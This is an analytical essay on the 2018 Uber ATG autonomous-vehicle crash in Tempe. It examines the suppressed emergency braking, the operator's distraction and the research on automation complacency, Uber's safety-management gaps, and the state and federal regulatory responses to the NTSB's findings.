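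In *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, IIHS reports that pedestrian autobrake systems cut pedestrian crashes by more than a quarter overall but made no difference at night on unlit roads. That finding does not apply directly to North Mill Avenue, which had street lighting, but IIHS also saw large declines in performance in its own tests in the dark. David Zuby, its chief research officer, had said in 2018 that Volvo's system "would have prevented or mitigated this crash". The NTSB's wording, that it might have done so, fits the evidence better.

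### The case for suppressing false alarms

Uber ATG's fear of false alarms was reasonable, because a driver following at 45 mph may run into a car that brakes hard for no reason. When IIHS staff drove a Tesla Model 3 for 180 miles using adaptive cruise control, the car slowed unexpectedly 12 times, seven of them at tree shadows. The braking was mild, but IIHS engineer Jessica Jermakian warned that unnecessary braking could be a crash risk in heavy traffic, especially if it was more forceful.

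Uber's cars seem to have had a much worse problem. BuzzFeed News, in *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*, reported company figures showing that during one week of March 2017, the cars averaged 2 miles between "bad experiences" on a road in Scottsdale, Arizona. Uber used that term for incidents such as braking too hard or jerking forcefully. At that rate, a car would have had five or six on each lap of the Tempe loop. However, not every bad experience was a false alarm, and Uber ATG had another year to improve the software before the crash.

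The fleet's accident record also suggests that unnecessary braking could cause rear-end collisions. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber ATG recorded 37 crashes and incidents with the ADS driving, not counting the fatal one. In 25 of them, another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not report how many of these followed unnecessary braking, and drivers also rear-end ordinary cars, so the figure doesn't show how much unnecessary braking added to the risk.

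In a November 2017 internal email that Business Insider quoted, Uber ATG's engineers wrote that emergency manoeuvres were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention. They concluded that "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions in online operation". Within weeks they restored some of the car's ability to swerve, but they kept the restriction on hard braking.

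When the operator does nothing, suppression prevents a needless emergency stop if the hazard is false, but removes the last thing that might have slowed the car if the hazard is real. The argument for suppression doesn't cover the second case, apparently because the engineers assumed that an operator would already have dealt with any real hazard.

Business Insider's sources also suspected a less defensible motive, which was to make rides more comfortable for a planned public demonstration. Two days before the email, a product document had set a target of no more than one "bad experience" per ride in the demonstration, and gentler braking would help to meet it. The timing lends some support to this suspicion, but the reasons given in the email concern safety, and the sources were anonymous employees who were openly critical of management.

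Readers of Brad Templeton's blog post *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* argued over whether any delay was justified. One commenter thought a short delay sensible, since human drivers also start to brake for a plastic bag and then catch themselves. But they suggested only 0.1 to 0.3 seconds, and no delay if the car was already passing a bicycle or an unknown object in the next lane, an exception that would have covered Herzberg. Another participant objected that Uber ATG's rule delayed braking for every obstacle that called for an emergency stop, real or not, so it did not filter out false alarms.

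Both points seem right. A delay is worth having only if the system uses it to tell real hazards from false ones, and the danger grows quickly as the delay gets longer. In the calculation above, 0.3 seconds of delay adds more than 9 mph to the impact speed.

*Fast or Accurate?* (2022), a paper on conflicting goals in automated vehicles, treats the whole crash as a poorly handled trade-off between accuracy and speed. According to the paper, the sensors gave conflicting information about whether a pedestrian was there, and the car did not resolve the conflict in time to brake. This does not fit the log well, because every label from 5.2 seconds before impact onwards came from lidar. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the ADS had also placed the object in the car's path, and it did not need the right label to determine that it should stop. The trade-off applies better to action suppression, which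 used one of the last 1.2 seconds for checking.

### The NTSB's reply

The NTSB agreed with Uber ATG that briefly suppressing a planned action may be technically reasonable, because a system under development will raise false alarms and miss real objects. It objected to combining this delay with a design that did not brake hard once a crash had become unavoidable. The combination reduced the car's safety redundancy, the extra layers of protection that take over when one layer fails.

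The NTSB made a similar argument about City Safety, Volvo's collision-avoidance system. Uber ATG disabled it to solve a real technical problem, but did not fully replace the protection it had provided. In some respects the ADS was worse at avoiding collisions than City Safety. It braked less hard, and it did not brake hard to reduce the force of an impact it could not avoid. The NTSB noted that the effect of losing one layer of protection depends on what the other layers can do.

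Uber ATG could have accepted that its software was too unreliable to make emergency stops and provided some other protection. This answers the false-alarm argument better than claiming that the ADS should always have braked. Instead, Uber ATG relied on the operator to make up for both the loss of City Safety and the limits on the ADS, and the operator was not watching the road.

The operator may not have known how much depended on her. According to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024), which draws heavily on a 2022 report by Smiley, she believed that an automatic braking system was in place, but Uber had disabled it. If so, her process model of the car was wrong and made inattention seem safer than it was. However, the NTSB found that she had been trained and knew how the ADS worked, and it ruled out a lack of such knowledge as a factor in the crash.

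### Changes to the braking after the crash

When Uber ATG returned to public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, City Safety's warning and braking stayed on while the ADS was driving. Uber ATG had moved its radars to a different frequency to stop them interfering with Volvo's. The two companies had also set rules for which system took priority in different circumstances if both commanded emergency braking. Both original obstacles therefore had engineering solutions, though the NTSB does not report how much work they took or whether anyone had considered them before the crash.

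Uber ATG removed action suppression in stages, first shortening the delay and testing the effect. It also let the ADS brake as hard as its limits permitted when a crash was unavoidable, and raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³. If the maximum deceleration stayed at 7 m/s², the brakes could reach it in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. Under the same assumptions as before, braking with these settings from 1.2 seconds before impact would have reduced the collision speed to about 23 mph.

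In Uber ATG's simulation, the revised software avoided Herzberg because it predicted her path early enough to stop without an emergency manoeuvre. The ADS would still have hit her if it had recognised the danger as late as it did in Tempe.

Uber ATG saw no increase in false alarms when it road-tested the new settings at up to 25 mph. With these settings, the car can stop in about 11 metres from 25 mph, compared with 32 metres from 45 mph, the speed at which the company had tested in Tempe. A car that needs less distance to stop can wait longer before it has to brake hard, so the ADS has fewer occasions to raise a false alarm in low-speed tests.

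## Why was the operator not watching the road?

The operator was almost certainly watching a television show on her phone, and she spent about a third of the drive looking down. The NTSB attributed this to automation complacency. It also found that Uber ATG had made her job harder a few months earlier and rarely checked how operators did theirs.

### The gaze and phone evidence

One of the car's cameras faced the operator. About 15 minutes before the drive, it recorded her taking a phone from a backpack and putting it at the bottom of the centre console, out of the camera's view. NTSB investigators used the recording to measure where she looked, and for how long, on public roads. They excluded 7.5 minutes when the car was stopped in traffic. In the remaining 31.5 minutes, she looked down towards the console for nearly 11 minutes, or 34 percent of the time.

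The operator's longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at the 45 mph limit to travel a third of a mile. It came on the first lap, about 23.5 minutes before the crash, on the same section of North Mill Avenue. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. Seven of those glances lasted at least 3 seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9 seconds. The final one lasted 5 seconds, most of the time that the ADS was tracking Herzberg.

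The Tempe police obtained records from the streaming services on her phone and found that her account had streamed a show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., starting about three minutes before the car reached a public road. The Los Angeles Times (2018), in *Uber autonomous-SUV driver streamed ‘The Voice’ just before deadly Arizona crash*, identified the show as a musical talent show on Hulu. Her behaviour on camera is consistent with watching it. IEEE Spectrum, in *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, reported that she occasionally yawned or sang, and the police report quoted by the Washington Examiner noted that she sometimes seemed to smirk or laugh while looking down.

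The camera did not capture the phone's screen, and the streaming records cannot show whether the operator was looking at it at a particular moment. The police figure for how long she looked down is also lower than the NTSB's. Smart Cities Dive reports it as more than six minutes of a 22-minute trip. The police apparently measured a shorter part of the drive, but even their figure is over a quarter of that time.

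The operator gave investigators a different account. She said that her personal phone was in her purse and her company phone on the passenger seat, and that just before the crash she was using the tablet through which operators reported events to Uber ATG. But the tablet's data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes and that it had not displayed anything that required her to. She could have looked at its route map without leaving a trace in the data, but the camera recorded her looking towards the bottom of the console, below the tablet.

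The operator last used the tablet after an alert that the ADS was disengaging. She took control 3 seconds after the alert, recorded the event and soon switched the ADS back on. She could evidently respond to a warning, but the ADS did not warn her when action suppression began.

### Would an attentive operator have had time?

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. The range reflects uncertainty about when such an operator would first have noticed her.

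When radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was nearing the end of a curve. Drivers in a curve do not typically look outside their own lane, so even an attentive driver might have missed her. When the car entered the straight section 3.9 seconds before impact, Herzberg was already in the next lane, where a driver on a straight road would normally look.

The NTSB then subtracted the time needed to stop. The car was travelling at 44 mph, or 64.5 feet per second, and could brake at 0.92 g, or 29.6 feet per second squared:

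64.5 ÷ 29.6 ≈ 2.2 seconds

The NTSB gives 2.1 seconds, which leaves about 3.5 seconds to respond from the first position and slightly under 2 from the second. This is the cautious method described earlier. A less cautious estimate subtracts the stopping distance instead:

64.5² ÷ (2 × 29.6) ≈ 70 feet

A driver who noticed Herzberg on leaving the curve, 243 feet away from her, could therefore travel another 173 feet, for 2.7 seconds, before having to brake. The last column of the table gives the author's own figures by this method.

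| When the driver could first notice Herzberg | Distance to impact | Time to respond, NTSB | Time to respond, by distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first radar detection | 350 ft | 3.5 s | 4.3 s |
| On leaving the curve | 243 ft | 1.9 s | 2.7 s |

A driver watching the road could have seen the pedestrian despite the darkness. Four days after the crash, a police officer in similar dark clothing stood with a bicycle near the median while another officer drove the same car towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet. He or she was travelling at only 5 mph and knew what to look for, so an ordinary driver would probably have noticed a pedestrian from a shorter distance. NTSB investigators also found that visibility at the site was considerably better than it appears in the car's video.

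The estimate may still be generous, because people tend to act later when they supervise an automated car than when they drive. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a simulator, in daylight and after dark. Each drove manually and also supervised a system that steered and kept to 30 mph but could not respond to hazards. The drivers generally noticed hazards equally early whether driving or supervising, but when supervising they braked or steered about a second later for a pedestrian crossing from the left and about 0.6 seconds later for one crossing from the right.

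Uber ATG's operators had another reason to wait, because the company expected them to intervene only if a collision was imminent. If an operator needed one second to react and another to decide that the ADS was not going to stop, those two seconds would have used up the NTSB's shorter estimate and most of the 2.7 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. That conclusion is better supported than the police description of the crash as "entirely avoidable", which Smart Cities Dive reported.

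### Why reliability makes monitoring worse

An operator who finds a problem every few minutes has a reason to keep looking. When the automation almost never needs help, nearly every check finds nothing, and the operator's attention tends to drift. The NTSB therefore warns that better automation makes an operator more likely to become complacent and miss a failure.

Improving an automated driving system can leave its operator with less to do, and her reduced attention can cancel out the improvement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system makes 100 dangerous errors in a million miles and its operator misses 5 percent of them, leaving five uncorrected. If engineers reduce the errors to 10, but the operator then has so little to do that she misses half, five still go uncorrected.

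The NTSB cites an experiment from *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993). Forty people completed four 30-minute flight simulation sessions, tracking a target and managing fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, some of which it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at detecting the routine's failures.

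The experiment supports part of the NTSB's argument, because participants monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant than when it varied. However, it did not compare good automation with bad, and the effect disappeared when monitoring was the participants' only task. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise found complacency when manual tasks compete for the operator's attention. Complacency affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not overcome it. On that evidence, the Tempe operator's training and experience would not have protected her.

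*Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review, reports that studies of automated driving have consistently found that vigilance declines over time in realistic conditions. This is its reply to the psychologist Hancock, who has argued that the decline is largely a product of laboratory tasks. An experiment by Greenlee and others, described by Lee and colleagues, lasted 40 minutes, about as long as the Tempe drive. Participants pressed a button when they saw a hazard. Overall performance did not differ significantly between supervising an automated car and driving manually, but it declined more over time with automation. Participants increasingly raised false alarms and became worse at telling dangerous events from harmless ones.

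Most such studies use a single session, but the Tempe operator had completed the test route 73 times with the ADS driving, about 820 miles in total. *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her situation. Participants supervised an automated car on five simulated 25-minute city commutes over 9 to 13 days. They had a phone holder and a tablet with a video app within reach. The researchers reminded them to monitor the car but also told them to behave naturally and make the journey comfortable.

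In the first of two studies, the car had no problems until near the end of the fifth drive. The 22 participants trusted it more before the later drives than before the first. They spent about a fifth of each drive looking away from the road, and this share did not change significantly. Their glances away seemed to get longer, but the researchers did not test that trend statistically.

In the second study, the car handed control back to its 23 drivers five times per drive, with a warning each time. These drivers trusted the system less and checked the instrument display more often. Nkusi and colleagues conclude that encountering a system's limits helps keep people attentive.

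The ADS in Tempe was far from flawless and had disengaged earlier in the same trip, but a car can often brake awkwardly or hand back control and still hardly ever need its operator to save someone's life. An operator who sees many small, harmless errors may come to assume that errors in general are harmless. This could explain how complacency developed around an unreliable system, although nobody has tested this explanation on Uber ATG's operators.

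### How Uber ATG changed the job

When the operator began training in 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The other, called an event tagger, used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. During September and October, Uber ATG combined the two jobs. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to run more test cars and that a new tablet had made tagging simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The operator had started as a tagger and moved to the combined role on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

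Tagging an event while the car was moving took one or two touches on the tablet, but the person responsible for watching the road now had to look away at times to do it. The NTSB criticised this extra demand, but it probably mattered little on the night of the crash, since the operator had not used the tablet for 19 minutes. Losing the colleague probably mattered more, because a second person might have seen Herzberg and would very likely have noticed a show playing for the whole drive.

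Uber ATG could have used the inward-facing camera to make up for some of this loss, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Managers usually made spot checks after a report of a possible violation. The company could not say how often they made these checks, because it kept a record only when a check found something.

Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber ATG fired nine and retrained nine, although its policy called for firing anyone who used a phone while operating a vehicle. Eighteen is about 7 percent of the 254 operators employed at the time of the crash. Many more operators may have broken the rule, since nobody watched most of the recordings.

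Removing the second operator also made the camera less useful. Most checks of the recordings depended on a report from a colleague, and an operator alone in a car had no colleague to make one. Investigators found no evidence that Uber ATG had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. No colleague had reported her, and the company had never reprimanded her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. The reward was for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, not for how well she watched the road.

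Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, accused the company itself of automation complacency. In a statement attached to the report, he argued that Uber ATG had removed the second person from its test cars partly because the tests were going well. The company said it made the change to run more cars, but both explanations could be true, since managers would hardly have left one person in charge if they had expected the ADS to need frequent intervention.

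### Complacency or misconduct?

The research on complacency mostly concerns people who try to monitor a machine and do it badly, but the Tempe operator broke a rule she knew. A gradual loss of vigilance during that evening's drive cannot explain this, because she put her phone in place before setting off and her account began streaming before the car reached a public road.

The NTSB does not fully resolve this difficulty. It describes her 26.5-second look as "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction", but also calls her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The second description goes too far if it means that complacency typically leads people to stream television at work. The 1993 experiment gives some support to the misconduct explanation, because participants monitored well when they had no other task, and the operator had chosen her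 competing task.

Complacency is more convincing as an explanation of why the choice seemed safe to her. Landsberg asked why anyone would do this and pointed to her 73 successful runs. A driver who looks down for 26.5 seconds in an ordinary car will probably leave the lane and get a fright. The ADS kept the car in its lane, so she could look down repeatedly without consequence. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) adds that partial automation can weaken drivers' sense of responsibility for what the car does, even though they remain legally accountable.

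Recordings of her earlier trips might have helped distinguish the two explanations. If she had looked down longer and more often as the months passed, that would suggest growing complacency, while disregard for the rule would be the better explanation if she had watched shows since her first solo shift. The NTSB report does not describe her behaviour on those trips.

Whether the operator was deliberately using a phone or had let their attention wander should have made little practical difference to Uber ATG. It had already caught 18 operators using phones before the crash, so it could expect others to do the same, whatever their reasons. Regular review of the recordings could have revealed both problems.

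### Two operators and live gaze monitoring

When Uber ATG resumed road tests in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. The person in the driver's seat only had to watch the road and take over when necessary. The one in the passenger seat handled the tablet and also watched the road and the ADS. Uber ATG limited time in the driver's seat to 4 hours per shift and required a break after 2. Before the crash, operators could drive for 4.5 hours without a break.

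The company also installed cameras that tracked the driver's attention in real time. If the driver looked away for several seconds, the system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. The NTSB said these changes, together with the second operator, began to address the oversight failures.

A chime that sounded only during the operator's last look down might not have saved Herzberg. Nkusi and colleagues used a warning that began after 5 seconds, the limit in a current United Nations regulation. The operator's last look lasted about that long, so she would already have been looking up when the warning came. A 3-second limit would have alerted her about 3 seconds before impact. By the earlier calculation, she would then have had 1.8 seconds to begin full braking in time to stop. Live monitoring would probably have helped more because it would have intervened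 earlier. Her 26.5-second look alone would have triggered an alert and a report more than 20 minutes before the crash.

Gaze monitoring has since become part of mainstream car-safety testing, and from 2026 Euro NCAP requires continuous eye and head tracking for its highest ratings in this area. But drivers can still respond too late while facing the road. At the end of the first study by Nkusi and colleagues, the car failed to slow for a construction barrier and gave no warning. At 30 km/h, the 22 drivers had 5.8 seconds between the first sign of the failure and a collision. Although the car had monitored their gaze throughout, two hit the barrier and six others came within 1.5 seconds of hitting it.

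## What did Uber's management and the regulators leave uncontrolled?

At the time of the crash, nobody at Uber ATG had the sole job of judging whether it was safe to test the cars on public roads, and no government agency had required the company to show that it was. The division employed more than 1,000 people in five cities. Its head of operations, who had to keep the fleet running, was also the safety manager and had to decide when the fleet should stop. The NTSB noted that this person had no experience in safety management.

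### The four parts of a safety management system

A safety management system (SMS) is an organisation's set of procedures for finding hazards, deciding how to control them and checking that the controls work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's version has four parts: policy, risk management, assurance and promotion. Other transport industries have adopted it, and the NTSB used it to describe what Uber ATG lacked.

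Safety policy sets out methods and responsibilities. Uber ATG had no formal safety plan, so no document specified which department assessed which risk. Staff had Uber's corporate "norms" instead, which the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* reproduces. One was "We do the right thing. Period." In another, the company praised "bold bets" and said that failure "makes us smarter". Neither norm covered who could halt a test. Uber ATG did have a technical team for system safety, so the gap was mainly in operational safety, meaning how the company used the cars on the road.

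Uber ATG didn't always follow the written policies it had. It required drug tests before employment, at random, on reasonable suspicion and after accidents. But it did no pre-employment testing of employees who started after May 2017, including the Tempe operator, who joined that June. She never took a drug test. Her supervisor reached the scene right after the crash, but neither the supervisor nor any other manager asked for one. The NTSB ruled out operator impairment as a factor, so the lack of testing did not contribute to the crash.

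Risk management determines which controls an operation needs, but Uber ATG's did not ensure that the software accounted for jaywalkers. The company trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorised dummies on a closed course. Yet even after about 50,000 runs of the Tempe route, the software, designed by another part of the company, assigned jaywalkers no crossing goal.

A developer can reasonably rely on an operator to deal with hazards that its software cannot yet handle. But the operator then becomes the main control, and any decision that weakens this control needs a fresh assessment. Uber ATG had its reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking, restricting the ADS's own braking and removing the second operator. According to the NTSB, however, it lacked a mechanism for assessing risk. Without one, nobody had to work out the combined effect of the three decisions.

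Safety assurance means continually checking that the controls work. Uber neglected this by seldom reviewing the camera recordings, so managers had no routine way of learning whether operators followed the rule against using phones.

Safety promotion covers training and communication. The NTSB's example is that the phone ban appeared in a general policy booklet and operators did not acknowledge each rule separately, although that is usual in the industry. This is the weakest of the four examples, because a separate signature would hardly have told the operator anything new. The NTSB's factual report records that trainers went over the ban with her in June 2017 and that she signed a form agreeing to follow the driver policies. Posters beside the drivers' lounge in Tempe also prohibited phones in the left seat. Fatigue is a better example, since the company's only communication about it was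 a memo to supervisors in February 2018.

### What employees had warned of

On 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed Uber ATG head Eric Meyhofer and six other executives and lawyers. Miller warned that the software was dangerous, that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", and that the operators were poorly trained and often kept their jobs after repeated mistakes. The Information made the email public that December in *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*.

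Miller also wrote in the email that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", as Corbett (2018) reported in *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*. According to Smart Cities Dive, Miller added that the cars hit something every 15,000 miles and that operators had to take control every one to three miles. Several incidents were not investigated promptly, including one in which a car drove along a sidewalk. The technology site Packt Hub reported Miller's proposals that everyone on the project, from developers to operators, should have the authority to ground the fleet, and that more staff should have access to the incident database.

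The email seems genuine. The Information checked the email's claims with current and former employees, and Uber's statement to Corbett did not dispute them. Uber said its internal safety review had covered the same information.

Miller's claim of damage every other day would mean about 14 cases in February alone, while the crashes and incidents that Uber ATG recorded with the ADS driving averaged roughly two a month. The two counts are compatible if Miller included minor scrapes and damage that operators caused while driving manually. Miller blamed operators as well as the technology, so the February figure does not measure how badly the ADS drove. Uber ATG's records partly support the complaint about discipline, since the company fired only half of the operators it caught using phones.

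The passages that journalists quoted do not mention pedestrians, changing labels or suppressed braking. Miller was warning about the general state of the programme. Uber ATG's managers could not have repaired it in five days, but they could have halted road tests at any time, as they did in every city the day after Herzberg died.

Business Insider also described an email that a lead safety driver sent to Meyhofer a couple of days before the crash. The driver complained about how operators were managed and about their working conditions, including the decision to put only one in each car. This may be the same email as Miller's, since the descriptions overlap. The outlet's seven sources, all current or former employees, also said that engineers knew the software had trouble recognising pedestrians and predicting their paths. Leaders of the software teams heard about hundreds of problems every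 week. One source called the company's offline testing, which runs the software on a computer instead of on the road, "almost nonexistent".

Another engineer blamed poor communication, saying that one team would not know that another had disabled a feature, or that a feature had failed on the test track. That would help explain how separate decisions, each defensible on its own, left the operator as the only safeguard.

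Uber disputed some of what these anonymous sources said. The recommendations Uber ATG received from its own reviewers are a useful check on the sources' claims.

### The reviews and the reorganisation

After the crash, Uber ATG carried out an internal audit and hired a consulting company to review its safety culture. According to the NTSB, the audit's recommendations included consistently requiring software to pass offline tests and a set of track tests before it went on the road. This suggests that the company had not been doing so consistently, which supports the engineers' complaints about testing. The audit also recommended an independent system that would brake when a collision was imminent, and measures of operators' performance that rewarded attentiveness.

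The external review recommended a safety management system (SMS), a senior manager for operational safety, unannounced checks on operators and an up-to-date job description for every position. It also asked the head of Uber ATG to set up more channels for communication and feedback. This last request fits Business Insider's account, in which drivers complained that their reports changed nothing.

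Uber ATG acted on much of this advice. It created a safety department under a manager with long experience in safety, and hired a specialist from aviation to run operational safety. It moved the operational safety and training teams out of the operations department and made them independent of development and testing, so the people who judged the risk no longer worked for those who needed the tests to go ahead.

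The company also introduced "concern reporting", which let any employee ask for testing to be suspended for safety reasons. This resembles Miller's proposal but is weaker, because a manager must still approve the request.

The SMS took much longer. It was still at an early stage when NTSB investigators visited in May 2019, and the new head of operational safety expected full implementation to take four or five years. By then, Uber ATG had been testing on public roads again for five months, though only at low speed on a one-mile loop.

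Employees disagreed about how much had changed. At a company meeting, staff asked Dara Khosrowshahi, Uber's chief executive, about the division's culture, and he admitted several times that "we have screwed up", according to Business Insider's *We have screwed up*. For a later investigation, Business Insider interviewed ten current and former employees, some of whom doubted that the company had fixed its internal problems. A leaked staff survey from the same period showed that employees felt good about the cars' safety but were stressed.

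### What the states required

Arizona could have controlled the tests more closely without passing a new law. The NTSB records that the governor's order of August 2015 allowed the director of the state's transportation department to issue any further rules the director considered necessary. But the order also instructed the officials who might have restrained the industry to support it. It told state agencies to take any steps needed to support the testing of self-driving vehicles, and it created an oversight committee to advise on how best to advance that testing.

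The department had no process for checking the written statements that the March 2018 order required for cars with nobody inside. The exemption for cars with an operator makes sense if the operator is a reliable safeguard, but the state did not ask developers to show that their operators were reliable.

The NTSB compared Arizona with California and Pennsylvania. The table gives their rules for tests with an operator aboard, as they stood in 2019.

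| | Arizona | California | Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | None needed | A permit, compulsory | A permit, voluntary, though all six developers had one |
| What the developer must show | Nothing beyond the rules for ordinary vehicles | Operator training, active monitoring and earlier tests in controlled conditions | Twelve safety criteria and a safety plan that covers operators' fatigue and inattention |
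| Review by the state | None | Officials can ask for more information before approving | Officials asked all six for more information before approving |

Pennsylvania's rules come closest to addressing what went wrong in Tempe. A developer that wants to test above 25 mph there must put a second person in the front of the car or give a single operator enhanced training. Under those rules, Uber ATG would have had to justify testing at 45 mph with one operator. But Pennsylvania didn't publish this guidance until July 2018, after the crash and after Uber ATG had already tested in Pittsburgh. State officials told the NTSB that the events in Tempe had strongly influenced the guidance.

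California's permit system might not have prevented the crash. In December 2016 the state revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars because the company had not applied for permits, and Uber moved the cars to Arizona. A few months later it applied in California and got a permit. Uber ATG trained its operators for three weeks and told them to monitor the road at all times, so it could meet the main permit conditions on paper. The failure in Tempe was that the operator did not follow that instruction, and an official cannot judge from an application alone whether operators will.

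The NTSB was cautious about presenting either state as a model, since no comprehensive study had measured the effect of state rules on safety. It cited Koopman and Osyk's criticism of California's requirement that developers report each year how often the ADS disengages. A developer can improve its figures by letting the ADS keep driving when it should hand over control. Uber ATG had a similar problem internally. According to Business Insider, it conceded in its own safety report that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". If managers value miles driven without human help, an operator may hesitate to take control.

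In *The Wild, Wild West*, a student note in the *Arizona Law Review*, DeArman criticises the state's laissez-faire approach. The note quotes Governor Doug Ducey's inaugural address of January 2019, ten months after the crash: "Arizona is open for business, government has gotten out of the way". DeArman argues that the legislature should create a taskforce with the power to regulate the industry. Such a body would not depend on the goodwill of a governor who had invited the companies in.

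### The gap in federal oversight

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for vehicles, while the states license drivers and regulate traffic. This division does not suit a test car with an ADS well, because the computer and the person in the driver's seat may share control. Federal standards did not require automatic emergency braking, so Uber ATG did not violate them by switching off Volvo's system.

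NHTSA had issued guidance that named 12 safety areas and invited developers to publish a self-assessment covering each. It neither required these self-assessments nor evaluated the ones it received. By late 2019 it had received 16, while California alone had approved 62 permits for testing with an operator. Uber ATG submitted its first in November 2018, more than seven months after the crash.

The guidance was also vague about monitoring the driver's engagement, the point that mattered most in Tempe. It encouraged developers to consider whether such monitoring was "reasonable and appropriate", which the NTSB called a weak case for it. In *Highly Automated Vehicles*, the NTSB's chairman, Sumwalt (2019), told a Senate committee that 21 states had no rules for testing automated vehicles. Developers in those states did not have to account to anyone for their test procedures until something went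 wrong. Sumwalt also said the agency remained concerned about the safety culture of the many other developers doing similar tests.

### The six recommendations and their fate

The NTSB asked for six things:

1. NHTSA should require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing a developmental ADS on public roads.
2. NHTSA should evaluate these reports continually and determine whether they include adequate safeguards, such as monitoring of the operator.
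3. Arizona should require an application to test, with a plan for managing the risks of crashes and inattentive operators.
4. Arizona should have a group of experts evaluate each application before granting a permit.
5. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators should tell the states about the crash and encourage them to adopt the same two measures as Arizona.
6. Uber ATG should complete its SMS.

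The response is clearest for the first two recommendations. In a letter of 6 March, NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory. The agency argued that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information, and that voluntary disclosure was the quickest way to transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider the recommendations once there was more consensus.

NHTSA's argument has some merit, because no accepted test exists for how well an ADS perceives its surroundings, as the NTSB had acknowledged. But the first recommendation only required developers to submit a report, which doesn't need such a test, and neither does much of the second. An official can find out how many people are in the car, whether anyone monitors them and who is in charge of safety without testing the software. Asking about these things would have exposed much of what was wrong at Uber ATG.

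NHTSA asked the NTSB to classify its reply as an "acceptable" response. The NTSB had rated an earlier NHTSA reply unacceptable. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, the NTSB had asked NHTSA to verify that carmakers restrict partial automation to the roads it was designed for. NHTSA said it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. Sumwalt described NHTSA's reactive approach as misguided.

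In June 2021 NHTSA began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. These reports give the agency information it lacked in 2018, but only after a crash. The NTSB had wanted someone to examine the safeguards before the cars went onto public roads.

When the NTSB issued its report, Arizona had not changed its rules for tests with an operator aboard. In October 2018 the governor had issued an order calling for a research institute on automated vehicles, which would recommend policy but have no role in approving tests. In 2021 the state passed House Bill 2813, which put much of its earlier approach to automated vehicles into statute but did not add the application process that the NTSB had recommended.

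The fifth recommendation was weak because it went to an association of state officials, which can advise its members but cannot bind them. The association's May 2018 guidelines had already suggested that each state name a lead agency and form a committee on automated vehicles, but they did not suggest that developers submit a safety plan for approval.

Uber ATG accepted the need for an SMS and planned to have it fully in place by 2024. In August 2020 it updated its voluntary self-assessment and promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). Four months later Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora, another developer of automated vehicles. The sale closed in January 2021, about three years before the SMS was due to be complete.

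### Does "culture" explain the lapses?

The NTSB's reasoning about safety culture is partly circular. The agency describes Uber ATG's safety culture as inadequate, "exhibited by" a lack of risk assessment, oversight and staff trained in safety management. It then calls the poor risk assessment and oversight "a consequence of" that culture. If the same lapses are both the evidence for a bad culture and its effects, calling the culture inadequate labels the lapses but doesn't explain them.

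Evidence from outside the crash can help avoid this circular reasoning. If a general disregard for safety procedures caused the lapses in Tempe, we would expect to find lapses in unrelated areas too. Investigators found that Uber had neglected drug tests and had no fatigue policy. Neither played a part in Herzberg's death, but both follow the same pattern as the unreviewed recordings.

However, an organisational gap alone would produce the same evidence. If no department is responsible for enforcing a rule, people will tend to neglect it whatever they value. The NTSB's definition of culture does not separate these two explanations, because it includes an organisation's competences as well as its values, so a shortage of qualified safety managers already counts as a fault of culture.

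The employees' warnings also suggest that Uber ATG's staff did not all share careless values. Miller cared enough about safety to write to seven senior people, and some engineers were appalled at the emphasis on a comfortable ride. These employees had no power to stop the cars, and the managers who had that power either did not hear the warnings or did not act on them.

Bonuses and fear of closure may explain why Uber's managers left safety risks uncontrolled. Business Insider's sources said that some employees received bonuses for reaching milestones quickly, whether or not they had tested carefully. Senior managers also worried that Khosrowshahi, who had become chief executive in 2017, would close the division, and they planned to impress him with a ride around April 2018. Uber replied that only a few people had been eligible for milestone bonuses and that it had since abolished them. Even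 so, the account fits Rasmussen's description of organisations drifting towards danger under ordinary pressure, which could have happened even if the managers sincerely valued safety.

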